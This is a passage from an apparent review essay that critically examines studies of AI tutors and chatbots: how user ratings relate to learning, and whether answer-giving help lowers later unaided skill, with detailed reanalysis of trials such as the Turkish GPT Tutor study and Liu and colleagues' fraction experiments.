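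Approval and later performance can also both be high for unrelated reasons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms, run by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor. Students helped by the supervised AI got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students helped by a human tutor alone, though the uncertainty intervals overlapped. In a survey of the 17 tutors, 82% chose being able to support several students at once as the AI's most useful feature. They would have the same reason to welcome the system if each student learned slightly less.

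### What ratings get right

Later skill is only one of the things people want from help. Someone who uses a chatbot to finish a tedious form may want to save time, avoid mistakes and feel less stressed, and may never fill in that form again. The user's own report is close to the best evidence available about stress. One cybersecurity student valued the AI tutor because it did not make them feel judged, and no exam score could show that they were wrong about this. Ratings can also track performance. The calculus students gave better ratings to professors whose classes did better in the current course, and the people who used ChatGPT on the law-school problems were right that they had done well, though they overestimated how well.

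But even immediate benefits can be hard to judge. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped up their work by about 20%, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Users' ratings may therefore be unreliable not only about learning but also about time saved, which seems like something people should notice without a test.

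### Three claims about approval and later skill

Doubts about ratings can amount to three different claims. The first is that approval does not predict later skill. The second is that the help people like more tends to leave them less able. The third and strongest is that choosing help by its ratings, for example by keeping the assistant that users prefer, lowers later skill.

Approval can carry some information about learning, so the common claim in debates about teaching that it carries none is too strong as a general rule. A Harvard Gazette story about the physics experiment quotes the view that student evaluations seem "completely uncorrelated with actual learning", and Deslauriers and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Uttl, White and Gonzalez whose title includes the claim that ratings and learning "are not related". But felt learning was more informative among physics students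 who knew more. The negative relation that Carrell and West found, if real, would also be informative, since a dean who wanted better engineers could use it to choose calculus professors with lower ratings.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) comes close to claiming that higher approval goes with lower later skill. It describes a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", in which features that earn an AI tutor high ratings, such as immediate answers, may undermine learning. The argument draws mainly on earlier research into how people misjudge their own learning. The physics experiment supports an inversion when comparing two teaching methods on a same-day test, and the calculus data support a weak one over a longer period. Eleftheriou and colleagues found something similar with AI in a small sample. But Contractor and Reyes found high approval alongside better unaided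 scores, so an inversion can happen but is not a general law.

The link between approval and learning can also depend on whether a study compares users or assistants. Suppose researchers randomly give people assistant A or assistant B. On average, users of A rate it 4.5 out of 5 and later score 60 on a test without AI, while users of B rate it 4.0 and score 70. Among users of the same assistant, those who gave one more star might still score 5 points higher, because people who followed the explanations were happier with them. A researcher who surveyed only A's users would conclude that approval goes with learning, but if a company chose A for its higher ratings, its users would score 10 points lower than if it had chosen B.

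The claim about selection therefore needs evidence about the options someone is choosing between. If approval were unrelated to later skill across those options, choosing by approval would be no worse for skill, on average, than choosing at random. If the relation were negative, the harm would depend on its strength and on how much the options differed. For the calculus professors, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an estimated drop of about 0.016 standard deviations in later scores. Training an assistant on ratings can also produce behaviour that was not among the original options, so figures like this may be a poor guide to its effects. None of these studies tested selection directly. To do that, researchers could randomly assign people either an assistant chosen for its ratings or one chosen without them, and later test everyone without AI.

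## Answer-giving and hint-giving tutors

Answer-giving help supplies the finished solution on request. Hint-giving help offers cues, questions or feedback and leaves the solution to the user. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in the Turkish mathematics trial. Students whose chatbot would give them answers scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had no AI. Students whose chatbot used the same language model but was instructed to give hints scored about the same as those who had no AI.

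### Two chatbots in one school

The researchers ran the trial in autumn 2023 at a large high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes from the ninth to eleventh grades. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. The teacher first reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. Students then worked on practice problems and finally took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to take the practice seriously but also to copy.

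Only the practice period differed between the groups. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. The other classes got laptops on which students could use only the researchers' chatbot, in one of two versions. "GPT Base" looked and behaved much like ChatGPT. The researchers included the problem in its prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a student's messages. They also asked GPT-4 to help the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. Students who typed "what is the answer?" usually got an answer.

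"GPT Tutor" had the same screen but a much longer prompt. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask what the student had done so far before helping, to reveal as little as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. Teachers at the school supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, with advice on how to respond to them.

In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT-4's prompt contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps leading to it. GPT-4 was to ask students who had not started what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn those who thought the slope was 2 that the equation was not in the form that shows the slope directly. A hint could include the next step, so a persistent student could presumably still get much of a solution piece by piece.

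The school fills its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions, subject to the timetable and the supply of laptops. They left honours classes out of the main analysis because the school doesn't fill those at random. The main sample had 839 students.

### Practice and exam scores

The 2024 working paper by Bastani and colleagues gives the scores behind the percentages. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100. Each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades, their teacher, the session and a few other differences.

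| | Practice, with any AI help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The practice gains of 48% and 127% were therefore about 14 and 36 points, and the 17% exam deficit was 5.4 points. The problems were hard, and even the control group got less than a third of the exam marks.

The standard error of the exam deficit is 2.2 points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 1 to 10 points. The researchers also preregistered a simpler comparison without the adjustments, which gave a deficit of 3.5 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.7, or about 11% of the control group's average. That interval is probably too narrow because the comparison ignores that classmates share a teacher and a lesson. Both analyses support a real deficit at this school, but its size is less certain than the 17% figure suggests.

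The trial can't show whether the GPT Base students lost skill, because they took no unaided test at the start of each session. Their teacher had just reviewed the topic and they practised it for only part of a lesson, so it seems more likely that they learned less than they would have without the tool.

Both chatbots also made practice scores more equal within classes, but exam scores were about as spread out as in the control group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores might have thought the weaker students were catching up.

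### What "no detected deficit" means

The GPT Tutor students scored 0.4 points below the control group on the exam, with a standard error of 1.3. The 95% interval runs from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher, so the trial can't rule out a 3-point deficit, which would be more than half as large as the one estimated for GPT Base.

To show that a tutor is safe, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a deficit matters and then collect enough data to rule it out. If the school cared about any deficit larger than 1 point, the standard error would have to be about 0.5 points instead of 1.3, even if the two groups scored the same. That would take roughly six or seven times as many classes.

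There is better evidence that GPT Tutor was less harmful than GPT Base. In the simpler comparison, GPT Tutor users scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than GPT Base users, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.2. Fan rightly says the trial suggests, but does not establish, that a tutor's design can prevent the harm.

Students using GPT Tutor got more than twice as many marks in practice as the control group, on problems that closely matched those on the exam, but did no better on the exam itself. Students who had struggled through the same problems with a textbook seem to have learned about as much. A school that bought the laptops to raise exam scores would not have raised them, at least on a test given in the same session.

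### Hints, or correct solutions?

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding the full solution and in having the correct one. The second difference mattered a lot in 2023. When the researchers asked GPT Base "what is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic slip 8% of the time. GPT Base users may have done badly on the exam because they copied solutions without thinking, or because they studied wrong ones.

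Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main cause. They argue that if GPT Base's wrong methods had misled students, students should have done worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to use a wrong method on the matching practice problems. They found no significant sign of this. During practice, GPT Base's arithmetic slips lowered students' scores about as much as its wrong methods did. High-school students should find arithmetic slips easier to catch, so many were probably not checking its answers.

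This is a reasonable argument, but the regression behind it leaves more room for doubt than the conclusion suggests. From the same regression, one can estimate the exam deficit for a problem that GPT Base never gets wrong. It is 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it could easily be zero. The deficit would be a further 2.9 points for a problem on which GPT Base always used a wrong method, and a further 9.9 for one on which it always made a slip. Weighting these by how often each error occurred roughly recovers the overall deficit:

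3.5 + 0.42 × 2.9 + 0.08 × 9.9 ≈ 5.5.

By these estimates, about two-thirds of the deficit would remain if the answers were always right. But all three figures are imprecise, so errors could have caused much more than a third of the deficit, or none of it.

In the regression, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it never got wrong, compared with 34 for GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's big lead in practice therefore seems to have come mostly from having the right solutions, and is weak evidence about the value of hints.

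Separating the two causes would require testing four chatbots, one for each combination of giving answers or hints, with or without the teachers' solutions. The trial included two of them. The most useful addition would be one that gives correct answers on request, because newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023. Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments come close to testing this, since their assistant had the solutions. Fan reports that people who had used it still did worse alone afterwards, so a deficit can occur without wrong answers. But participants could choose whether to ask for answers or hints, so the experiments can't show what would have happened if the assistant had refused to give answers.

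Showing people solutions can also help them learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics experiment with 274 participants. Those who got worked solutions written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which explanations from GPT-4 improved learning more than correct answers alone. People who tried the problems before reading the explanations gained the most, but those who read first also benefited. These results fit the older research in which people guessed the word paired with "whale" and learned from then seeing the answer. A chatbot that gives full solutions might do little harm if students tried each problem first and then read the solution properly, but GPT Base did not require them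 to do either.

### What students thought of the two tutors

After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. The GPT Base students had done worse than the control group but didn't rate their learning or performance significantly lower. The GPT Tutor students rated their own exam performance higher than the control group students rated theirs, although the two groups' scores were about equal. They also rated the practice session as more useful preparation.

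The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Base students offered 2.2 minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor students offered 3.7 minutes more. These offers are an unclear measure of approval, as is a student's return for more help, because both could reflect either good teaching or a failure to learn.

These answers are further evidence that students can't easily tell how help has affected them, but they don't support the idea that students prefer help that harms them. The GPT Tutor students did better on the exam than the GPT Base students, and they seem to have valued their chatbot at least as much. If the school had kept the more popular chatbot, it would probably have kept the better one.

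This does not show that students like hints. The researchers compared each group's opinions with those of the control group, not with each other, and the 1.5-minute difference between the two chatbots is small given the uncertainty. GPT Base was also wrong about half the time, so students may have liked GPT Tutor better because it was right. A chatbot that gave correct answers on request might have been more popular than either.

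### A physics tutor at Harvard

At about the same time, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active classes in a Harvard physics course for life-science students. Kestin and Miller had also worked on the 2019 experiment in which physics students felt they learned less from active classes but scored higher after them.

The 194 students had two lessons in consecutive weeks, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. In the first week, one group went to class, where students worked on problems together and got feedback from the instructor. The other group worked through the same activities at home with the AI tutor while the researchers supervised over Zoom. The groups swapped for the second week. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes how Kestin set up the tutor. He gave it the correct solutions and the feedback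 he planned to give in class. He told it to keep its messages to a few sentences, reveal only one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before it showed them the answer.

Students averaged 4.4 on the test at the end of the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). They also spent less time on the AI lesson and reported significantly more engagement and motivation. (Despite the headline, what roughly doubled in the Gazette's account was the learning gain.)

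The claim that learning doubled depends on how one calculates the gain. An independent re-analysis, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), uses public data from the 2025 paper of the same title by Kestin and colleagues. The median score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, and the median pretest score for everyone was 2.75. Subtracting 2.75 from both gives gains of 1.75 and 0.75, a ratio of about 2.3. Subtracting each student's own pretest score instead gives median gains of 1.58 and 1.21, so the gain with the AI tutor was about 31% larger.

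Adjusted for pretest scores, the tutor's estimated advantage was 0.69 points, which would raise a typical student's final score by about 20%, with an interval from 12% to 26%. Only 63% of the students took part in both lessons, and among them the advantage was slightly smaller, at 0.61 points. This is a clear advantage over a class that the researchers considered very well taught, though it is well short of double.

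Approval and learning rose together here, whereas in the 2019 experiment they moved in opposite directions. In both studies, students responded better to the alternative to the active class. They learned less from it when it was a smooth lecture and more when it was the AI tutor. The comparison is loose, because one study asked about felt learning and the other about engagement and motivation, but it suggests that we need to know what the alternative was before reading much into students' preference for it.

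Kestin's trial can't show that withholding answers helped, because no students used a version of the tutor that gave full answers straight away. Students using the tutor also worked alone, at home and at their own pace, and the researchers credit the pacing and the personal feedback.

This tutor beat a good class, while GPT Tutor did no better than a textbook. One possible reason is that the Harvard students were learning new material, whereas the Turkish students were practising a topic their teacher had just reviewed. Kestin thinks AI tutors are best at introducing a subject, and he told KQED that early signs suggested his tutor helped with basic homework problems but not advanced ones. The students, subjects and tests also differed, so this explanation for the two results is only a guess.

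### Advice that students don't use

Hints may help because they leave the work to the learner, but *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that leaving more work is always better. The study followed 329 students through a twelve-week university course in design and programming, where they wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and got AI feedback on their drafts. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three kinds of feedback.

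One student wrote a multiple-choice question about media queries, a way of adapting a web page to different screens. The directive feedback was to replace one of the wrong options with a more plausible one, and it included the wording. The reflective feedback was a question about whether the wrong options all belonged to the same category or one stood out. The mixed feedback combined instructions with questions like this.

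Students revised their work after 21.1% of directive feedback, 12.1% of reflective feedback and 27.5% of mixed feedback. The reflective group revised significantly less often than either of the others, but the difference between directive and mixed feedback was not significant. Mixed feedback was the longest, averaging 134 words against 83 for directive and 97 for reflective, so students may have revised more often only because it contained more suggestions.

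The reflective questions led to no change about 88% of the time. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some students considered the questions and decided to leave their work as it was, while others were overloaded, but the study did not directly measure what students were thinking. The time between feedback and submission averaged an estimated 87 seconds in the reflective group and 108 seconds in the directive group. The difference was not significant, and it gives no sign that the reflective questions made students work harder.

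A student who reads a question about her work and moves on hasn't practised much, and neither has one who tries to recall an answer and fails. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, a later preprint by Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2026), describes limited uptake as a general problem with AI feedback.

Revising more didn't lead to noticeably better work in this trial, and it doesn't necessarily mean that students learned more. Final quality averaged 3.62 out of 5 with directive feedback, 3.72 with reflective and 3.75 with mixed, and the differences were not significant. Most of the work was already good, with a median score of 4.3, which left little room for improvement. Students' confidence in their work didn't differ significantly either.

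Alsaiari and colleagues measured how students responded to feedback but did not test them unaided afterwards, so any of the three groups might have learned the most. Fan therefore gives this trial too much weight by counting it among three that together show that the kind of help people get changes what they can later do alone.

Besides the Turkish trial, Fan's list includes one other, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. People made the attempt themselves and then got specific advice on it, so they didn't have to choose between a ready-made answer and an open question.

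### Measuring approval and later scores together

Few trials randomly assign people to answers or hints and then record both their approval and their later unaided scores. Bastani and colleagues ran one, but their answer-giving chatbot was often wrong, and Eleftheriou and colleagues ran another that was very small. In both trials, people given hints later scored higher unaided than people given answers. Neither trial shows whether people would still approve of hints if the alternative were a chatbot that reliably gave correct answers.

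A better trial would give both chatbots the correct solutions and vary only whether students could get them on request. Students would give their ratings right after practice, then take one unaided test that day and another some weeks later. Bastani and colleagues asked for opinions after the exam, when students already had some idea of how it had gone, whereas a company normally collects ratings before any such test.

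Students in a trial usually can't switch assistants. On the Turkish school's laptops, a student who was tired of being asked about slopes had no other chatbot to open, and a teacher and a staff member were in the room to enforce this. At home, she could paste the problem into another assistant and get the answer in seconds. A hint-giving tutor could therefore do well in a supervised classroom but teach very little elsewhere, because the students who most wanted answers would stop using it.

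## How long the effect lasts, and whether it is skill or willingness

The Turkish students sat their exam in the same session as their practice, and Liu and colleagues tested their participants within minutes of removing the AI. A deficit measured that soon could be a brief effect of losing the AI that is gone by the next morning, or a lack of learning that would still show at the end of the year. Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total and let them skip any problem, so the results separate wrong answers from skipped problems. The paper has since passed peer review, and Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) reports that they presented it at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling.

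### Three short experiments

The first two experiments used fractions, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether video-game tournaments are sports, and chose which of four replies the second author would most likely give to the first. They first answered one question alone, then five more with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. Finally, everyone answered three alone.

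The figures below are for the last three problems in each experiment, when nobody had the AI. Problems that people neither solved nor skipped count as wrong.

| | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Second fractions experiment | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading experiment | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
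| | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, and each difference was statistically significant. It also skipped more problems in all three, but the difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment, which was the largest (P = 0.24).

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too big. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to limit the study to people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying GPT-5's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If random assignment made the groups alike, about 50 people in the AI group would have failed without GPT-5's help,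 and most of them stayed in and took the final test.

By a rough calculation, if everyone excluded would have solved none of the three test problems, including them would give scores of about 54% for the control group and 55% for the AI group, and the deficit would disappear. If each would have solved one problem, the scores would be about 63% and 56%, a gap of 7 points. Neither assumption is quite right, since some of them may have failed only the attention check, but the first experiment can't establish much by itself.

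In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead excluded people who solved none of the three pretest problems or failed an attention check, which removed 41 people from each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar that was later taken away. With these changes, the gap shrank to 6 points, close to the 7 points in the second calculation above. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the gap was 7 points (78% against 85%).

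The second experiment is the best evidence about fractions, but its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.36 standard deviations. Fan summarises all three experiments with a figure of about 0.42, which is the result for reading. The effect in the larger fractions experiment, which had more than three times as many people, was less than half of that.

The instructions are another reason for caution. In the second experiment, the control group read that they should use pen and paper and take their time, and the reading controls got similar advice about time. The AI groups read that they could ask the assistant for hints, answers or solutions as they liked. The control and AI groups therefore reached the final test with different ideas of how hard they were supposed to work, and this, rather than using the AI, may explain some of the difference in effort.

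### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Sixty-one percent said mainly to get answers, 27% said for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Chat records broadly supported the last group's account, since about 84% of that group had sent no messages.

| How people used the AI | Solved alone | Skipped |
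|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 77% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison between participants who asked for answers and those who asked for hints is not necessarily causal, because participants chose how to use the AI. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that asking for answers caused the whole deficit or that asking for hints did no harm.

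The people who never used the AI show why the warning matters. They solved 12 percentage points more of the test than the control group, although both groups had worked alone. The AI is unlikely to have taught them fractions, since they didn't use it. People who turn down answers from an AI are probably better at fractions or more conscientious than average. Removing them therefore leaves an AI group that is, on average, slightly worse at fractions or less conscientious, regardless of any effect the AI had.

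The four groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but its three one-step problems can't distinguish fluent people from those who just get by, and they barely measure how long a person will stick with a hard problem. The 12-point difference between the people who asked for answers and the control group therefore combines the effect of getting answers with the effect of being someone who asks for them.

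Other studies have the same difficulty. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that people who had requested AI help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. They may have asked because they were slower to begin with. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tried to account for such differences by comparing AI users with similar people. Heavy users did worse than comparable peers, while light users did about as well as matched non-users. But matching can only account for differences researchers have measured, and a person's reluctance to struggle is hard to measure.

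### What a skipped problem shows

Liu and colleagues describe skipping as a measure of motivation and persistence that is independent of ability. They argue that skipping was a deliberate decision not to engage, because participants knew that a wrong answer carried no penalty.

That is partly right, but since pay was flat, a skip shows only that the person didn't think an answer was worth the effort, and the effort required depends on ability. If eleven practice problems had made the control group faster at fractions, each test problem would have taken them less effort. The AI group could then have skipped more often without being any less willing to work.

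Skipped reading questions are harder to attribute to a lack of ability, because anyone can pick one of four options, and a blind guess will be right a quarter of the time. The AI group skipped 8% of these questions and the control group skipped 1%. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. However, the AI group's 8% amounts to only about 20 skips. When the researchers left out the two lowest scorers in the AI group, its skip rate fell to 6%, which was still significantly higher than the control group's.

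Skipping explains only about half of the AI groups' deficit. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 17 fewer problems per hundred than the controls, with 9 more skipped and 8 more answered wrongly. The split was 3 and 3 in the second experiment, and 7 and 6 in the third. Among the problems people attempted, the AI groups solved roughly 71%, 79% and 83%, compared with 83%, 83% and 90% for the controls. If the AI groups had mostly skipped problems they would have failed anyway, their success rate on the rest should have been higher than the controls'.

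The extra wrong answers may reflect less skill or less care. A person who wants to be finished can type a hurried guess instead of skipping. Counting skips therefore doesn't neatly divide the deficit into willingness and skill, because low willingness and low skill can each cause both skips and wrong answers.

The Turkish students' exam counted towards their grades, and those who had practised with GPT Base still did worse. Because they had a reason to keep trying, indifference is a less plausible explanation for their lower scores than it would be for low scores among online volunteers paid a flat fee.

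### Why people might stop trying

Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The first is that the AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. After eleven problems that GPT-5 could solve in seconds, three minutes spent working out a common denominator feels like a long time. They compare this to people getting used to a higher income and then finding their old one inadequate. They think the process can reinforce itself, since each request for an answer makes unaided work feel more burdensome and the next request more attractive.

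The second mechanism is what people learn about their own ability. Someone who works through a hard problem and gets it right learns that she can, but if she asks for the answer instead, she doesn't learn this and may later give up on a problem she could have solved.

A simpler explanation is that losing the assistant lowers people's effort for a few minutes. The AI group knew from the instructions that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, but not which ones, and it disappeared without further warning when the test began. They may have been irritated or thrown off at first, then settled down by the tenth problem. This is close to the first mechanism, since both depend on a contrast with how easy the work had just been. If ten minutes with an AI can change how much effort seems reasonable to someone, that change might reverse after a similar time without it.

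Recent practice is another possible explanation, and it has little to do with feelings. The control group had just solved, or tried to solve, eleven or twelve fraction problems themselves, so they were warmed up in a way the AI group was not. The first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, also repeated one from the practice phase. Controls who had worked it out a few minutes earlier would have found it easier the second time, while someone who had copied 11/20 from the assistant would have gained less from the repetition.

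These explanations lead to different predictions:

- If people are reacting to the removal, or have got used to quick answers, a long run of unaided problems should show the AI group skipping a lot at first and less later on.
- If they lack practice, they should catch up only as fast as practice teaches them, and a night's sleep shouldn't help much.
- If they underrate themselves, their guesses about whether they can solve each problem should be too pessimistic. Asking people for such a guess before each problem would test this.

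Three test problems in a fixed order can't show any of these patterns, especially since the last one, 3/4 ÷ 1/2, was the easiest. Evidence from other studies on self-knowledge doesn't clearly fit either. People who used ChatGPT on law-school admission problems overestimated their scores, but they were judging work they had done with help rather than what they could do alone.

Even a drop that lasts only a few minutes could matter for some people. Someone who uses an assistant all day has nearly always used it in the last few minutes, so she might give up early whenever she has to work unaided. If she is a student, giving up early also means less practice, so even a brief effect could mean she learns less over a year. Liu and colleagues say that effects might accumulate like this, but that they don't know whether the deficit lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows or fades with daily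 use.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing people. He assigned each of 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university a topic in artificial intelligence. They had two weeks to research it and had to give a ten-minute presentation on it to a small group of other students. He let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT and told the others to use textbooks, course notes, library databases and ordinary web searches.

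About 45 days later, Barcaui invited the students to a session without saying what it was for, and gave them a supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%. This difference of 11 percentage points was 0.68 standard deviations, and its 95% interval, calculated from the reported scores, is about 4 to 18 points.

These students had not just lost access to an assistant, so brief irritation at losing it can't explain the result. If the study is sound, it is evidence that using ChatGPT can leave people knowing less, even after more than six weeks.

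One reason to doubt this result is that only 85 of the 120 students took the test. The groups lost almost equal numbers, leaving 43 students in the ChatGPT group and 42 in the traditional group, and the students who left resembled those who stayed in age, gender and initial knowledge. But different kinds of students may have left each group. For example, the least interested students might have dropped out of the traditional group because the work was tedious, while busy but able students dropped out of the ChatGPT group. The remaining groups would then differ even though they were similar in size.

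Barcaui also didn't check whether the traditional group stayed away from chatbots. More than 60% of the students were already frequent users, so some in that group probably used them. If using ChatGPT harmed their retention, the true difference would be larger than the one he found.

A bigger problem is that each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics evenly. An 11-point gap is 2.2 questions out of 20. If there had been ten topics, only two questions would have been on a given student's topic. Even if every ChatGPT user had got both wrong and every other student had got both right, the gap would have been only 2 questions. The result therefore can't simply reflect how well students remembered what they had studied with or without ChatGPT. It is still possible, because students could have learned about other topics from their classmates' presentations or read more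 widely while preparing.

Barcaui's study doesn't show that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, although he claims it does. He didn't test knowledge right after the presentations. He assumed in his forgetting curves that both groups started at 100%, so the group with the lower final score would appear to have forgotten more. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less in the first place.

The ChatGPT group reported studying for 3.2 hours and the others for 5.8. Barcaui adjusted the scores for study time and still found a difference of 0.65 points out of 10, which he takes as evidence that ChatGPT harms learning by more than the reduced study time explains. This part of the analysis is weak. The reported interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.19 to 1.11, but the standard errors he gives for the two adjusted averages imply a wider one, from about zero to 1.3. The reported test statistic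 for study time is also less than half what the averages and standard deviations imply. And students' reports of their hours are inexact, so adjusting for them would remove only part of the effect of studying less.

### Writing alone after ChatGPT

The most widely discussed study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), followed 54 people over several months. They wrote essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tools. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and estimated connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble quoting from them.

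In a fourth session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote alone, and people who had written alone used ChatGPT. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part, or nine in each direction if they split evenly. Those who had lost ChatGPT showed reduced brain connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as under-engagement.

Eighteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the design adds to the uncertainty. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that participants in the fourth session wrote about topics they had already covered. Familiarity could have changed their brain activity, and no group returned to an old topic with the same tool, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of switching tools. Stanković and colleagues estimate that the study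 needed about 159 people, although they assume a stricter standard of statistical power than is usual.

They also found that the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about the fourth session. According to the results section, people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than people who had switched the other way. The discussion reports the opposite. The discrepancy matters because this was one of the few measures of what participants could do after losing the tool.

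Connectivity is a poor substitute for such a measure. Stanković and colleagues note that weaker connectivity may reflect a different strategy, a shift in attention or lower motivation. A person who has already written about a topic might also need less effort to write about it well. Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes people's thinking in the long term.

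### Experiments that found no later deficit

Fan also describes an experiment with 117 participants by Yizhou Fan (a different researcher) and colleagues (2025). Participants who had ChatGPT's support wrote better essays, but the researchers detected no difference in how much people learned, how well they applied it elsewhere, or their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake). Records of what people did during the task showed that the ChatGPT group checked their own work less, a pattern Yizhou Fan and colleagues call "metacognitive laziness".

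This counts against the idea that a better assisted result always comes with a large loss afterwards, but it can't rule out a small loss. With 117 people, even a study with just two equal groups would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The finding on motivation is also only loosely related to skipping, since a person can stay interested in a subject and still not feel like doing three more problems.

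Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, used a game in which players intercepted moving targets, worth different numbers of points, before they escaped. An AI suggested the best moves, and the researchers varied when players had its suggestions. Trattner reports that the suggestions helped players while they had them, but that the researchers detected neither lost skill nor extra learning afterwards. One possible reason is that players still had to carry out each move and could see the result. The game may also have offered little to learn.

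Other experiments have found gains. The Middlebury students who could use AI were still ahead a week later, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, despite spending less time and typing less. In a second experiment, the tool's users again did better than people who practised alone, but no better than people who only saw an AI-written cover letter they couldn't edit.

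That result is a problem for any account in which less effort must mean less learning. People can learn a lot about writing a cover letter just by reading a good one. They learn much less from the answer to a fraction problem, because 11/20 gives no hint of the steps that lead to it. The harm from skipping the effort may therefore depend on how much people can learn from a finished product about making another.

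### Weeks and months of use

A few longer studies have appeared, and the most relevant is a twelve-week trial with chess students. Some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while the system controlled the help for others. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the students who controlled their own help asked for it about five times per game in the first week and eleven times per game by the twelfth. They learned less than the others, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference remained in tests weeks after training ended.

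A gap that lasts for weeks is very unlikely to be a reaction to losing the assistant. But both groups had AI help, so the trial compares two ways of giving it and can't show how either group would have done without any. The rise in requests fits Liu and colleagues' idea that relying on help makes further reliance more attractive, but students may also have become better at using the system or met harder positions as they advanced.

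The MIT Media Lab describes a four-week study of fake news with three sessions. In each session, participants judged some news items alone, judged them again after discussing them with an AI chatbot, and then judged new items without help. The conversations improved their judgments of the items they discussed. Trattner, who attributes the study to Rani and colleagues, reports that accuracy before the conversations didn't detectably improve over the four weeks, while accuracy on the new items declined.

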